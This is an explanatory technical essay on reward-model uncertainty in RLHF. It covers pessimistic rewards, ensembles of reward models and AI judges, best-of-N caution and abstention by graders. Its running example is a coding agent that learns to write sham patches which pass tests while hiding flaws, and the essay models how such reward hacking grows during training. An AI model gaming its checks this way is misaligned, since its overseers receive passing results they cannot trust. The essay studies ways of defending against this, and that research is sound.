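Reward models usually learn from people's comparisons of two outputs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies a simple case in which an output's reward is a weighted sum of known features. In this case, people usually prefer the output with the higher reward, and they do so more often the larger the difference between the two rewards. The standard method picks the weights that make the observed comparisons most likely.

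With more comparisons, these weights approach the true ones, at least for the differences the comparisons cover, but a policy that maximises the fitted reward can still do badly. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four actions in which such a policy loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic version chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across all sets of weights that fit the data about equally well. In the same example, its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The results differ because the fitted reward can remain badly wrong about actions that rarely appear in the comparisons, even as its typical error shrinks.

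Comparisons give information only about differences between rewards. Suppose two outputs have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature cancels out, so comparing them gives information only about the second feature's weight. The absolute reward of each output stays uncertain however many times they are compared, and a pessimistic method that used this absolute uncertainty would penalise both heavily. Zhu and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty relative to a reference point, such as the most common set of features in the data. Training also responds only to differences, so the relevant uncertainty for the patches is about how a passing patch compares with the fallback.

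Zhu and colleagues argue that the KL penalty in ordinary training already acts as a kind of pessimism. It keeps the policy close to its starting point, where the reward model has seen more data. This can discourage unfamiliar exploits, but the penalty does not change the starting mixture of sound and flawed outputs within an indistinguishable set, as the formula for the ideal policy showed.

Others subtract an explicit penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) scores each of N sampled responses as the reward model's estimate minus λ times a measure of uncertainty, then picks the highest-scoring one. The method is only as good as that measure, and whether a reward model's uncertainty can reveal hidden flaws is a separate question.

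### Is pessimism the best rule?

Xiao and colleagues question whether these guarantees are specific to pessimism. They consider rules that score each action by its average plus α/√n, where n is the number of times the action was tried. The rule is pessimistic when α is negative, optimistic when it is positive, and uses the plain average when it is zero. As long as α stays within the usual confidence range, all these rules have the same worst-case loss, up to a logarithmic factor. This is because the worst case depends on the action with the fewest trials, and adjusting its score can't make up for the missing data.

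Comparing rules on individual problems instead of by their worst case does not produce a winner either. Xiao and colleagues prove that for any rule, there are problems where its loss is arbitrarily many times that of the best reasonable rule for that problem. For example, if the data include many examples of every bad action but few of the good ones, a pessimistic rule will pick a bad action, while an optimistic one will pick a good action.

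Such problems become rarer as the number of actions grows. Pessimism needs plenty of data on just one good action, whereas optimism needs it on every action worse than some good one. With two actions, each rule does better about half the time. With ten actions, five of which are chosen at random to have unlimited data, the probability that pessimism has the smaller upper bound on its loss is at least 99.6%. The actual losses followed the same trend in simulations.

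Xiao and colleagues do find one criterion that favours pessimism. If the loss on each problem is measured relative to the difficulty of predicting the best action's value, pessimism is close to optimal, and the other two rules can be arbitrarily worse. A pessimist therefore does well when the data contain good information about the best option.

Pessimism is attractive in the patch example because the grader can check the fallback completely and the fallback is reasonably good. If the only outputs a grader can fully check are nearly useless, a pessimist will still choose them, and the case for pessimism is much weaker.

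### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

Pessimism can also protect a policy from a bad reward function. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 offline agents, many of them on deliberately wrong rewards, which were zero everywhere, random, or the true rewards with the sign reversed. On several datasets, these agents still did well. In a task where a simulated robot has to hop forward quickly without falling over, they often did better than the policy that had collected the data, and sometimes better than agents trained on the true reward.

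Li and colleagues attribute this to the agent's pessimism and a lucky feature of the data. A pessimistic agent avoids situations that the data do not cover, so it learns behaviour that keeps it within the data for a long time. In the hopping data, a run ended when the robot fell, so long runs were mostly good ones. The agent therefore learned to stay upright just by learning to stay within the data.

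The effect disappears without that coincidence. In a running task where every recorded run had the same length, agents with wrong rewards mostly did no better than the policy that had collected the data. They also did worse on data from a wide mixture of policies, which contained many behaviours they could imitate without doing the task well. So a more diverse dataset can make an agent more sensitive to errors in the reward. Li and colleagues add that if the data is biased against the behaviour the user wants, even the right reward may not produce it.

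If nearly all the patches in a coding agent's data are sound, a strong pull towards the data will keep flaws rare, even ones that the grader cannot detect. But if flawed patches are common, the pull will preserve them, because they count as familiar too. In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed every unsafe step from the data before training, and the resulting agents were generally safe. They used safety labels that came with the benchmark, but nobody has such labels for the undetected flaws in passing patches.

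### The price of a passing patch

With a share p of flawed patches, a passing patch in the running example is worth 1 − 10p on average, which beats the fallback's 0.3 only when p is below 7%. More generally, let g be the value of a sound output, −h that of a flawed one and f that of the fallback. Accepting is better when

g − p(g + h) > f, which means p < (g − f)/(g + h).

The break-even share depends heavily on both the harm and the fallback:

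| Value of a flawed patch | Fallback worth 0 | Fallback worth 0.3 | Fallback worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| −99 | 1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| −999 | 0.1% | 0.07% | 0.02% |

The first column applies when the only alternative is to leave the defect alone. When there is a better alternative, it is right to reject more passing patches, even though the patches are no worse.

The −9 in this calculation already counts the full harm of a flaw. If the trainer knows p and p will not change, 1 − 10p is the correct average, and a lower reward only gives up value. The reason to go lower is that the trainer's estimate of p might be wrong, or p might change.

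### A formula for the pessimistic reward

How much lower? Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula from the idea of an adversary. Let P be the trainer's beliefs about an output's true value r. For a passing patch with p = 2%, P gives a probability of 98% to r = 1 and 2% to r = −9. The adversary may replace P with any other distribution Q that makes the output look worse, but has to pay β · KL(Q‖P), where the KL divergence measures how far Q departs from P. The pessimistic reward R is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

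R = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖P) }.

To find the minimum, let Z = E_P[exp(−r/β)] and define the distribution Q\*(r) = P(r) · exp(−r/β)/Z, which shifts probability towards low values. Writing out KL(Q‖Q\*) and multiplying by β gives

E_Q[r] + β · KL(Q‖P) = β · KL(Q‖Q\*) − β log Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore does best by choosing Q\*, and

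R = −β log E_P[exp(−r/β)].

A large β penalizes changes heavily, so the adversary stays close to the trainer's beliefs. For example, the adversary raises the probability of a flaw from 2% to 5.3% at β = 10, but to 99.8% at β = 1.

Three simpler rules follow from the formula. As β grows, R approaches the mean of P. As β approaches zero, the worst value dominates the average inside the logarithm, and R approaches the minimum. Expanding the logarithm in powers of 1/β gives

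R = mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …,

and dropping everything after the second term leaves the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Researchers had already used all three rules to combine the scores of several reward models, but mostly as rules of thumb.

For the patches, the formula becomes R = 1 − β log(1 − p + p · exp(10/β)). The table gives R at p = 2%, where the variance is 1.96. The last column gives the share of flaws at which R equals the fallback's 0.3.

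| β | Pessimistic reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.80 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 4.2% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 2.4% |
| 2 | −1.75 | 0.31 | 0.28% |
| 1 | −5.09 | −0.18 | 0.005% |
| 0.1 | −8.61 | −9.00 | Practically 0 |
| Approaching 0 | −9 | No lower limit | 0 |

The variance rule badly understates the risk of a rare disaster. At β = 2, it gives a passing patch a slightly higher reward than the fallback, while the full formula gives it a reward more than two points lower than the fallback. The rule is exact when the possible values follow a normal distribution, but a 98% chance of 1 and a 2% chance of −9 is far from normal. At β = 1, the variance term subtracts 0.98 points, and the next term in the expansion, which the rule omits, subtracts another 3.14. When β is below 0.1, the rule subtracts too much and gives rewards below −9,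 the worst possible value. Hahami and colleagues show the same overshoot for a group of ten reward models.

They still recommend the variance rule as a default for small groups, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the later terms. With so few scores, every version of the formula can miss a rare disaster. If a trainer draws ten possible values for a passing patch from the distribution above, there is an 82% chance that all ten equal 1, in which case the mean, the minimum and the full formula all give a reward of 1.

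The choice of β matters as much as the beliefs. At p = 2%, the pessimistic reward drops below the fallback when β is about 4.4. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the coefficient of the KL penalty in training to avoid tuning another number, but they also say that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal.

Uncertainty about r does not always call for a lower reward. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula by treating an output as "optimal" with a probability that rises with its reward, and averaging over the uncertainty. The result, β log E_P[exp(r/β)], is never below the mean of r. At p = 2% and β = 1, it gives a passing patch 0.98, while the pessimistic formula gives it −5.09 from the same beliefs. The pessimistic formula makes sense only if the trainer expects something to push the outcome towards the bad cases, as training does when it exploits a grader's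 mistakes.

### Uncertainty that more grading cannot remove

In offline reinforcement learning, pessimism fades as data accumulates. The margin for an action shrinks with the square root of its number of trials, so a hundred times as much data makes it ten times smaller. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) stresses that no amount of data reduces any natural variation in outcomes from one trial to the next. But the learner is estimating an average, and that estimate becomes more accurate with more trials.

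Grading more patches with the same checks has no such effect. Even after a million patches pass, the share of flawed ones among them could be 1% or 50%.

An audit by someone who can find the flaws does provide information about p. In the security study mentioned earlier, an expert judged 8 of 100 test-passing patches incomplete. The 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 4% to 15%. With the values from the patch example, the average passing patch is then worth between about 0.6 and −0.5, so it's unclear whether accepting is better than the fallback. If an audit of 10,000 patches also found 8%, the interval would narrow to 7.5% to 8.5%, and the fallback would be better. The offline theory applies as intended here, because a pessimist uses the upper end of the interval for p, and the interval shrinks as the auditors check more patches.

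Even a perfect estimate of p does not show which patches are flawed. If p were known to be exactly 2%, an offline learner would have no reason to go below the average reward of 0.8. The pessimistic formula with β = 1 would still give −5.09, because it treats the unavoidable chance of a flaw in each patch like uncertainty about the average. If a trainer insisted on the fallback as a result, the average reward would fall by half a point per task.

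### The need for a distinguishable alternative

A low reward has no effect by itself, because training responds only to differences between rewards for the same prompt. Buckman and colleagues make the same point about offline learning, where subtracting a large constant from every estimate "would achieve nothing".

Pessimism about passing patches therefore works only if the policy sometimes produces something that the grader can tell apart from them. Suppose a policy writes the fallback in 1% of its attempts and a passing patch in the rest. With eight attempts per prompt, 92% of the groups contain no fallback, and in those groups the reward for passing patches has no effect. If the policy writes the fallback in only 0.1% of its attempts, 99% of the groups contain none. The trainer may first have to teach the policy the fallback, for instance by training it on examples.

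When a group contains both passing patches and fallbacks, the exact reward for the patches may matter less than the formulas imply, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. If seven passing patches earn c and one fallback earns 0.3, this division cancels the size of the gap, so the update is the same for any c below 0.3, whether 0.2 or −9.

The level of the reward starts to matter when there is a third kind of output. Suppose some patches visibly fail the tests and get a reward of 0 because they leave the defect as it was. A passing patch with a reward between 0 and 0.3 then ranks below the fallback and above a visible failure. With a reward of −5.09 it ranks below both, so training makes visible failures more common whenever a group contains only those and passing patches. This is right if more than 10% of passing patches are flawed, because passing patches are then worse on average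 than doing nothing, but it is a serious mistake at p = 2%.

A low reward also has no direct effect on outputs that the policy doesn't sample during training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that bad outputs therefore receive fewer corrections as they become rare. Penalizing low-reward outputs more harshly usually lowers average performance. The paper's method trains a second model to search for low-reward outputs, then reduces the probability of those it finds. In the paper's experiments, this gave a better balance between average reward and the frequency of bad outputs. However, the method relies on the reward to identify bad outputs. All outputs in an indistinguishable set receive the same reward, so the search would not favor the flawed patches over the sound ones.

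### Which share of flaws to assume

All these calculations need a value for p, which may change during training. A reward that is right for the policy before training may produce a policy that writes a much larger share of flawed patches.

The coding agent in the earlier example makes real repairs that pass the checks 60% of the time and sham repairs that always pass. If 1% of its attempts are shams, and every sham is flawed, then 1.7% of its passing patches are flawed at the start of training. A passing patch is then worth 0.83 on average, and accepting it looks clearly right. In the idealised calculation, the flawed share of passing patches reaches the break-even 7% after about 100 units of training time. After another 35 units, it is above 60%, and a passing patch is worth less than −5 on average. A trainer who audited the policy only once, before training, would still reward passing patches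 as if they were worth 0.83.

The adversary in Hahami and colleagues' formula is one way to allow for this. Training can change the mixture of sound and flawed patches just as the adversary does, by moving from the original distribution P to another distribution Q. The definition of R guarantees that if the mixture moves by a KL divergence of D, the average true value of a passing patch is at least R − βD, for every choice of β. Going from 2% flawed patches to 7% takes a divergence of only 0.039 (using natural logarithms), and going to 100% takes 3.9. So if an audit finds p = 2%, and the mixture then moves by a divergence of less than 0.039, passing patches are still worth more than the fallback.

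Measuring the mixture directly requires finding the flaws, but a trainer can estimate how far the policy's whole distribution over passing patches has moved, and the mixture cannot have moved further than that. This estimate will often be far too cautious, because a change in variable names counts as much as a change in substance. In a long patch, changes in style alone could probably use up the allowed 0.039.

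The remaining option is to audit the policy repeatedly as it trains and base the reward on the upper end of the latest interval for p. The audits have to be frequent enough to catch a rise like the one above, where the share went from 7% to over 60% in about a quarter of the training time. Without audits, the only safe assumption is p = 100%, which gives every passing patch a reward of −9 and effectively bans the whole class. If the true share would have stayed at 2%, the ban loses half a point on every task.

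## Can a reward model's uncertainty show where to be cautious?

A pessimistic trainer has to decide how much to subtract from each reward. Audits can supply that number for a whole class of outputs, but they take expert time. If the reward model's uncertainty showed which scores were unreliable, the trainer could subtract a lot from those and little from the rest, with less expert time.

### Measuring uncertainty

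An ordinary reward model outputs a single number. It may give 0.8 both to a common kind of answer and to something unlike anything in its training data, so the score alone can't distinguish the two cases.

The usual remedy is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and measure how far their scores spread. Training many whole models is expensive, so cheaper versions share one language model and vary a small part of it, such as the output layers. *RewardUQ* (2026), a side-by-side comparison of four methods, also covers one that needs no group. It represents an output by a list of features z, taken from the language model, and sets the uncertainty to

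u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), with H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI.

The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and the rejected output, and λI is a small constant term. The uncertainty is lower when the two outputs in the training comparisons differed more often in the features that matter for this output.

*RewardUQ* compared four methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that none was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that keep the language model fixed did much better when it had already been tuned as a reward model, which most earlier studies had not done. Larger models brought diminishing returns, apparently because they were more often overconfident. The comparison measured only the quality of the uncertainty estimates, not what happens when a policy is trained against them.

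A single reward model can also output a distribution of possible rewards, which the pessimistic formula of Hahami and colleagues takes as input. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of a predicted range from held-out labelled examples so that a chosen share of the labels falls inside. Its version of GRPO then reweights the advantages according to the uncertainty. On three preference datasets, this reduced exploitation of the reward model compared with standard GRPO. But the guarantee concerns the labels, so if the labellers overlooked a flaw, a narrow range around the wrong value still counts as well calibrated.

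Detectors of unfamiliar outputs measure how much an output differs from typical ones, without using the reward model's score. The theory is that a reward model is least reliable on outputs very different from those it was trained on.

### Groups of reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of such groups as a defence for language models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers in place of human judges. Coste and colleagues then trained groups of five much smaller reward models on those labels, changing only the random seed. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

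With a single small reward model, the true score rose and then fell as optimisation continued. Rating each answer by the lowest score from a group of reward models, or by the group's mean score minus a multiple of the variance, prevented this fall when the task was to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. Final scores were about 30% higher than with a single model, and about 75% higher when labels had been flipped. In reinforcement learning, the groups also needed a KL penalty to prevent the fall. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

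The test was favourable because it defined the large model's labels as the truth. In practice, people write the labels, and a blind spot that most of them share passes to every reward model trained on their judgements.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, examined how much the reward models in a group differ. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On familiar data, the 25 were about equally accurate. But when each picked the best of 16 outputs for a dialogue or summarisation task, two models from different pretraining runs chose different outputs more than half the time. Training a policy against one of the reward models increased the disagreement.

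Reward models that shared their pretraining tended to overrate the same outputs, so groups with varied pretraining gave better protection. Even these groups did not prevent every mistake. Policies tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies tuned for summary quality wrote ones that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. In one case, all the reward models gave high scores to a long reply that did not answer the user.

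*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that as a group of reward models grows, a policy trained on the group's mean score approaches the best policy for the models' average reward. If the models' errors are independent and average to zero, that is also the best policy for true value. If the models share a bias, adding more of them only brings the policy closer to the biased target.

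### Adding caution to best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection samples N responses and picks the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N brings better responses, but also more chances to find one that the reward model badly overrates. *From Curiosity to Caution* bases its uncertainty penalty on a measure of unfamiliarity that needs no labelled examples.

The method starts by sampling ordinary responses from the language model on a set of training prompts. It runs each response through the frozen reward model and records the internal features at a middle layer, T(y). A smaller network P then learns to predict those features. On typical responses it becomes fairly accurate, while on unusual ones it does worse, so its error can serve as a measure of unfamiliarity:

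cautious score = r(y) − λ · ‖P(y) − T(y)‖².

The main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to generate responses and trained P only on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. MATH-500 has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard tests other kinds of reasoning. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Caution alone | Both |
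|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most familiar response worked best, so using the reward model made results worse there. On BigBench-Hard, combining familiarity with the reward model's score lost much of the gain from using familiarity alone.

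The choice of features mattered. When P predicted the output of a random network instead, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 75%. A larger P predicted the features more accurately but gave a worse detector, because it also predicted them well for unusual responses.

Some of the gain came from formatting. The prompts specified a format for the final answer, and familiar responses usually followed it. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution near the top of 1,000 responses, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The solution also lacked the required format, which probably made it look unfamiliar. On easy problems, most responses contained the right answer, and caution alone helped by filtering out badly formatted ones. It is therefore unclear how well the method detects faulty reasoning in a properly formatted response.

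The theory behind the method has a related limit. It represents each response as a vector v + w, where v lies in the directions that typical responses cover and w in the remaining ones. It assumes that the reward model is exactly right about v, so all its errors come from w. A penalty on the size of w then improves the selected response by an amount that grows with √(log N). But a patch with a hidden flaw may have w = 0 and still be worth −9, which the assumption rules out.

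The detector also learns what is typical from the policy's own samples, so any flaw that the policy already produces regularly counts as familiar.

### Shared and separate errors

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement within a group can reveal. Suppose J judges score an output y. The score from judge j is

r_j(y) = q(y) + b_j + e_j(y),

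where q is the true value and b_j a constant for the prompt, such as general leniency. The constant doesn't affect which output wins. In the simplest case, the remaining error has two independent parts,

e_j(y) = c(y) + u_j(y).

The *shared error* c is the same for every judge, while u_j belongs to judge j alone. Averaging the scores shrinks the separate errors and leaves c untouched. Disagreement is the spread of the scores around their mean. If the judges are equally lenient, the difference between one score and the mean is

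r_j − r̄ = u_j − ū.

Both q and c have cancelled. Write σ_c² and σ_u² for the variances of the two parts. Then

variance of the mean score's error = σ_c² + σ_u²/J,

average disagreement = σ_u² · (J − 1)/J.

The shared error appears only in the first line. Let ρ be the correlation between two judges' errors, which here equals σ_c²/(σ_c² + σ_u²). For five judges whose individual errors have a variance of 1, the formulas give:

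| Error correlation ρ | Variance of the mean's error | Average disagreement | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |

A trainer who took low disagreement as a sign of reliability would trust the worst of these groups most.

The last column is the number of independent judges whose mean would be equally accurate,

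J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.6, five judges count as about 1.5 independent ones (5/3.4). More judges hardly help, because J_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.7 here.

Could a cleverer calculation recover the shared error from the scores? Afrin and Shihab prove that it could not, at least without further assumptions. Take any function h(y) that averages zero over the possible outputs. Suppose the true values were q + h instead of q, and every judge's error were e_j − h instead of e_j. Each score would then be

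(q + h) + b_j + (e_j − h) = q + b_j + e_j,

exactly as before. Any statistic computed from the scores would also stay the same, although the true values and the shared error are different.

In the patch example, suppose five judges all give every passing patch a score of 1. They may be right that every patch is worth 1, or one patch in fifty may be worth −9 and all five judges overrate it by 10 points. (Any difference in the average goes into b_j.) The scores are identical in both cases, and disagreement is zero.

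Some methods get around the proof by assuming a particular structure for the errors, such as a few hidden traits that influence all the judges. Their estimate of the shared error is reliable only if that assumption holds.

### How independent are AI judges?

Measuring ρ requires the right answers, because they show when each judge is wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used questions that had each been answered by 100 people and treated the majority answer as correct. In the main task, nine AI judges from seven developers answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

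The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they counted as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such question. When all nine agreed, their answer was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected from independent judges. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions and the best single judge on 71.8%.

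Using judges from different developers barely helped. The three most closely correlated pairs all came from different companies, and keeping only the best judge from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it to 1.9. Weighted voting and similar methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the judges' actual accuracy and that of independent judges, even when they could use the right answers to set the weights.

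Many of these questions are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the pattern persisted on questions where at least 80% of people agreed (an effective number of 2.7) and on a test of choosing the better of two responses (2.0). The exact numbers may not carry over to patches, because none of the tasks involved reviewing code and the judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken.

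Afrin and Shihab point out that an average correlation is also a poor measure of how often *all* the judges fail together. A trainer needs to know that joint failure rate when a flaw is rare and harmful.

### What a larger search does

Afrin and Shihab bound how much a group can overrate the highest-scoring of K candidates. Let z_k be the error in the group's mean score for candidate k, leaving out the constant b, and let v be its variance. If large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution, then for any λ > 0,

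E[max z_k] ≤ (1/λ) · log Σ E[exp(λ z_k)] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives

E[max z_k] ≤ √(2v log K).

The selected candidate's error cannot exceed the maximum error, so this bound also limits how much the group overrates that candidate on average. On average, the selected candidate's true value falls short of the best candidate's in the sample by at most twice this bound.

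With 32 candidates, the limit is 2.6 for a single judge whose errors have a variance of 1. Five judges with ρ = 0.6 lower it to 2.2, and an unlimited number of such judges would lower it only to 2.0. Using 1,000 candidates instead of 32 raises the five-judge limit to 3.1, which more than cancels the gain from the extra judges.

Rare disasters break the assumption about large errors. If 2% of passing patches are worth −9 and the judges score them all at 1, the shared error has a variance of 1.96, but v would have to be about 12 for the bound to hold. With 32 candidates, the limit is then 9.2, only slightly below the largest possible error of 9.8. The bound also doesn't cover a policy that keeps training against the judges, because training can move the policy towards outputs where the judges make larger errors.

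Within an indistinguishable set all candidates tie, so a larger search leaves the mixture of sound and flawed outputs there unchanged.

In one of two tests with real reward models, Afrin and Shihab measured errors against a separate reward model that was not part of any group. A group of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. With 32 candidates, using this group instead of one model reduced the overrating of the selected response from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The selected response's shortfall in quality from the best candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first generator and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second.

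The other test used maths problems with checkable answers and a very small generator that solved 3% of them on a typical attempt. Picking the candidate with the highest mean score from five reward models, out of 32 candidates, gave a right answer on 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% had at least one right candidate. Using a single reward model was 2.8 percentage points worse on average than using all five. Taking the lowest score, penalising disagreement and weighting the models by their error patterns made no clear difference compared with the mean.

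### What an outside check adds

The scores can't reveal the shared error, so information about it has to come from elsewhere. Suppose a trainer has an outside measurement of quality, q + η, where η is random noise with variance τ². Subtracting this measurement from the group's mean score gives z − η, which has variance v + τ². The measurement noise looks just like an error shared by all the judges, so the trainer would overestimate v.

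Two independent checks solve this. If their noise terms are η₁ and η₂, the average product of the two measured errors is

E[(z − η₁)(z − η₂)] = v,

because every term that contains noise averages to zero. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab with a true v of 0.625, a single noisy check gave an estimate of 1.626, while two checks gave 0.623.

Checks with independent errors are hard to find. Two reward models from different families had a correlation of 0.42 on maths answers but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Independent noise around the same true value would not produce a negative correlation. Afrin and Shihab suggest combining different kinds of check, such as exact verification of the answer and a separate AI judge.

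Useful guarantees also require a lot of data. In their maths test, Afrin and Shihab had 80 pairs of checked responses. The typical estimate of v was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, so none of the guarantees were informative. They estimate that about 100,000 pairs would be needed.

A much smaller check can still improve how a group combines its scores. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) used 200 examples with known answers to fit the weight given to each of several models, and allowed negative weights. One experiment paired a model that answered multiple-choice questions about images with an artificial reward model whose accuracy could be set. When that accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the fitted weight became negative. The system then treated a high reward as evidence against an answer, and did better than if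 it had ignored the reward.

The 200 known answers were enough to show that the reward model was misleading, which the scores alone could not have shown. But the method can only reweight existing differences, so if every model gives a sound patch and a flawed one the same score, they stay tied under any weighting.

### Unfamiliar outputs and hidden flaws

If a grader's evidence is identical for two patches, its uncertainty is identical too, so penalizing uncertainty leaves them tied. A reward model that reads the full text of both patches will rarely give them exactly the same score, but it still can't distinguish them in practice if none of the differences it picks up relate to the flaw. Its uncertainty comes from the same features as its score, so it doesn't reveal the flaw either.

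A detector can therefore flag a patch that looks unlike the others, but not one that looks like ordinary good work and whose flaw leaves no trace in the features. Whether flagging helps depends on how many of the flawed patches look unusual. Suppose 20 of 1,000 passing patches are flawed and the average value of a passing patch is 0.80. If the detector rejects 100 odd-looking patches that include 15 of the flawed ones, the flawed share of the rest falls to 0.6% and their average value rises to 0.94. If it instead rejects 300 unusual but sound patches, and all the flawed ones look ordinary, the flawed share rises to 2.9% and the average value falls to 0.71. Training on the penalised reward would then push the policy away from unusual sound patches and towards the ordinary-looking group, which contains all the flawed ones.

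## What happens when the grader withholds a verdict?

A grader that cannot tell whether an output is good can decline to score it, which researchers call *abstention*. The effect on the policy depends on what happens to the output next. A stronger judge may score it, or the trainer may leave it out of the update. The policy can also abstain, by declining to answer when it is unsure.

### When to withhold a verdict

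Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trace the idea back to Chow, who studied a "reject option" for classifiers in 1957. Chow's rule compares the expected penalty for giving a verdict with the penalty for withholding it. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong verdict, 0 for a right one and d for withholding the verdict. A verdict with probability p of being right then has an expected penalty of 1 − p, so the grader should give it only if 1 − p < d, or equivalently p > 1 − d.

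Withholding the least certain verdicts lowers the error rate of the rest, but it also lowers *coverage*, the share of cases on which the grader gives a verdict. Suppose a grader could give 1,000 verdicts, with three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Wrong | Coverage down to this level | Error rate at that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1.0% |
| Medium | 300 | 30 | 90% | 4.0% |
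| Low | 100 | 40 | 100% | 7.6% |

If the penalty for withholding a verdict is 0.2, a grader following Chow's rule withholds only its low-confidence verdicts, 40% of which are wrong. If the penalty is 0.05, the grader also withholds its medium-confidence verdicts.

The last two columns trace a *risk–coverage curve*, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). They also studied an ideal case in which the labels contain no mistakes and the true rule belongs to a known class of rules. In that case, a grader is never wrong if it gives a verdict only where every rule that fits the data agrees, though its coverage may be small.

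Real graders need a weaker guarantee. The method in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) lets the user choose an error limit, then finds a confidence threshold that meets it with high probability. On ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, it could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% probability while giving verdicts on almost 60% of the images. A verdict counted as right if the true label was among the model's top five guesses. Such guarantees require a sample of cases with known answers. If 114 cases in the sample score above the threshold and all 114 verdicts are right, the true error rate above that threshold is below 2% with 90% confidence.

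The guarantee covers an average over the accepted cases, and it holds only while new cases resemble the sample, but a policy keeps changing the cases as it trains. As with conformal prediction, the guarantee also doesn't count errors that the labellers missed.

The grader is equally confident about every output in an indistinguishable set, so any threshold accepts all of them or none. If the grader withholds its verdict on passing patches because the share of flawed ones is above the break-even level, the sound patches get no verdict either.

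### Passing the case to a stronger judge

A cheap judge can settle the cases it is confident about and pass the rest to a stronger one. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built such a cascade from three AI judges that compared pairs of answers, starting with the small model Mistral-7B and ending with GPT-4. To measure a judge's confidence, they prompted it several times with different examples of human preferences and checked how much its verdicts agreed. They used a few hundred comparisons labelled by people to set each judge's confidence threshold. If GPT-4 also fell below its threshold, the pair got no verdict.

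On real conversations with chatbots, GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 77.8% of pairs. The cascade guaranteed at least 80% agreement while giving verdicts on 79.1% of the pairs, and the two cheaper judges gave 88.1% of those verdicts. Raising the target to 85% lowered coverage to 63.2%. The cascade met that target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, about the rate the theory guarantees. When Jung and colleagues simply trusted GPT-4's confidence instead, the target was met in 0.1% of the splits.

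People also agreed with one another less often on the pairs that got no verdict. Some of those choices were probably matters of taste, which a stronger judge could not settle.

A judge's confidence is less informative when the judge has to choose among many answers, as it might in a training group of eight or sixteen. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that higher confidence predicted agreement with people much less reliably with 20 candidates than with five. Picking a shortlist and then choosing from it mostly solved this problem.

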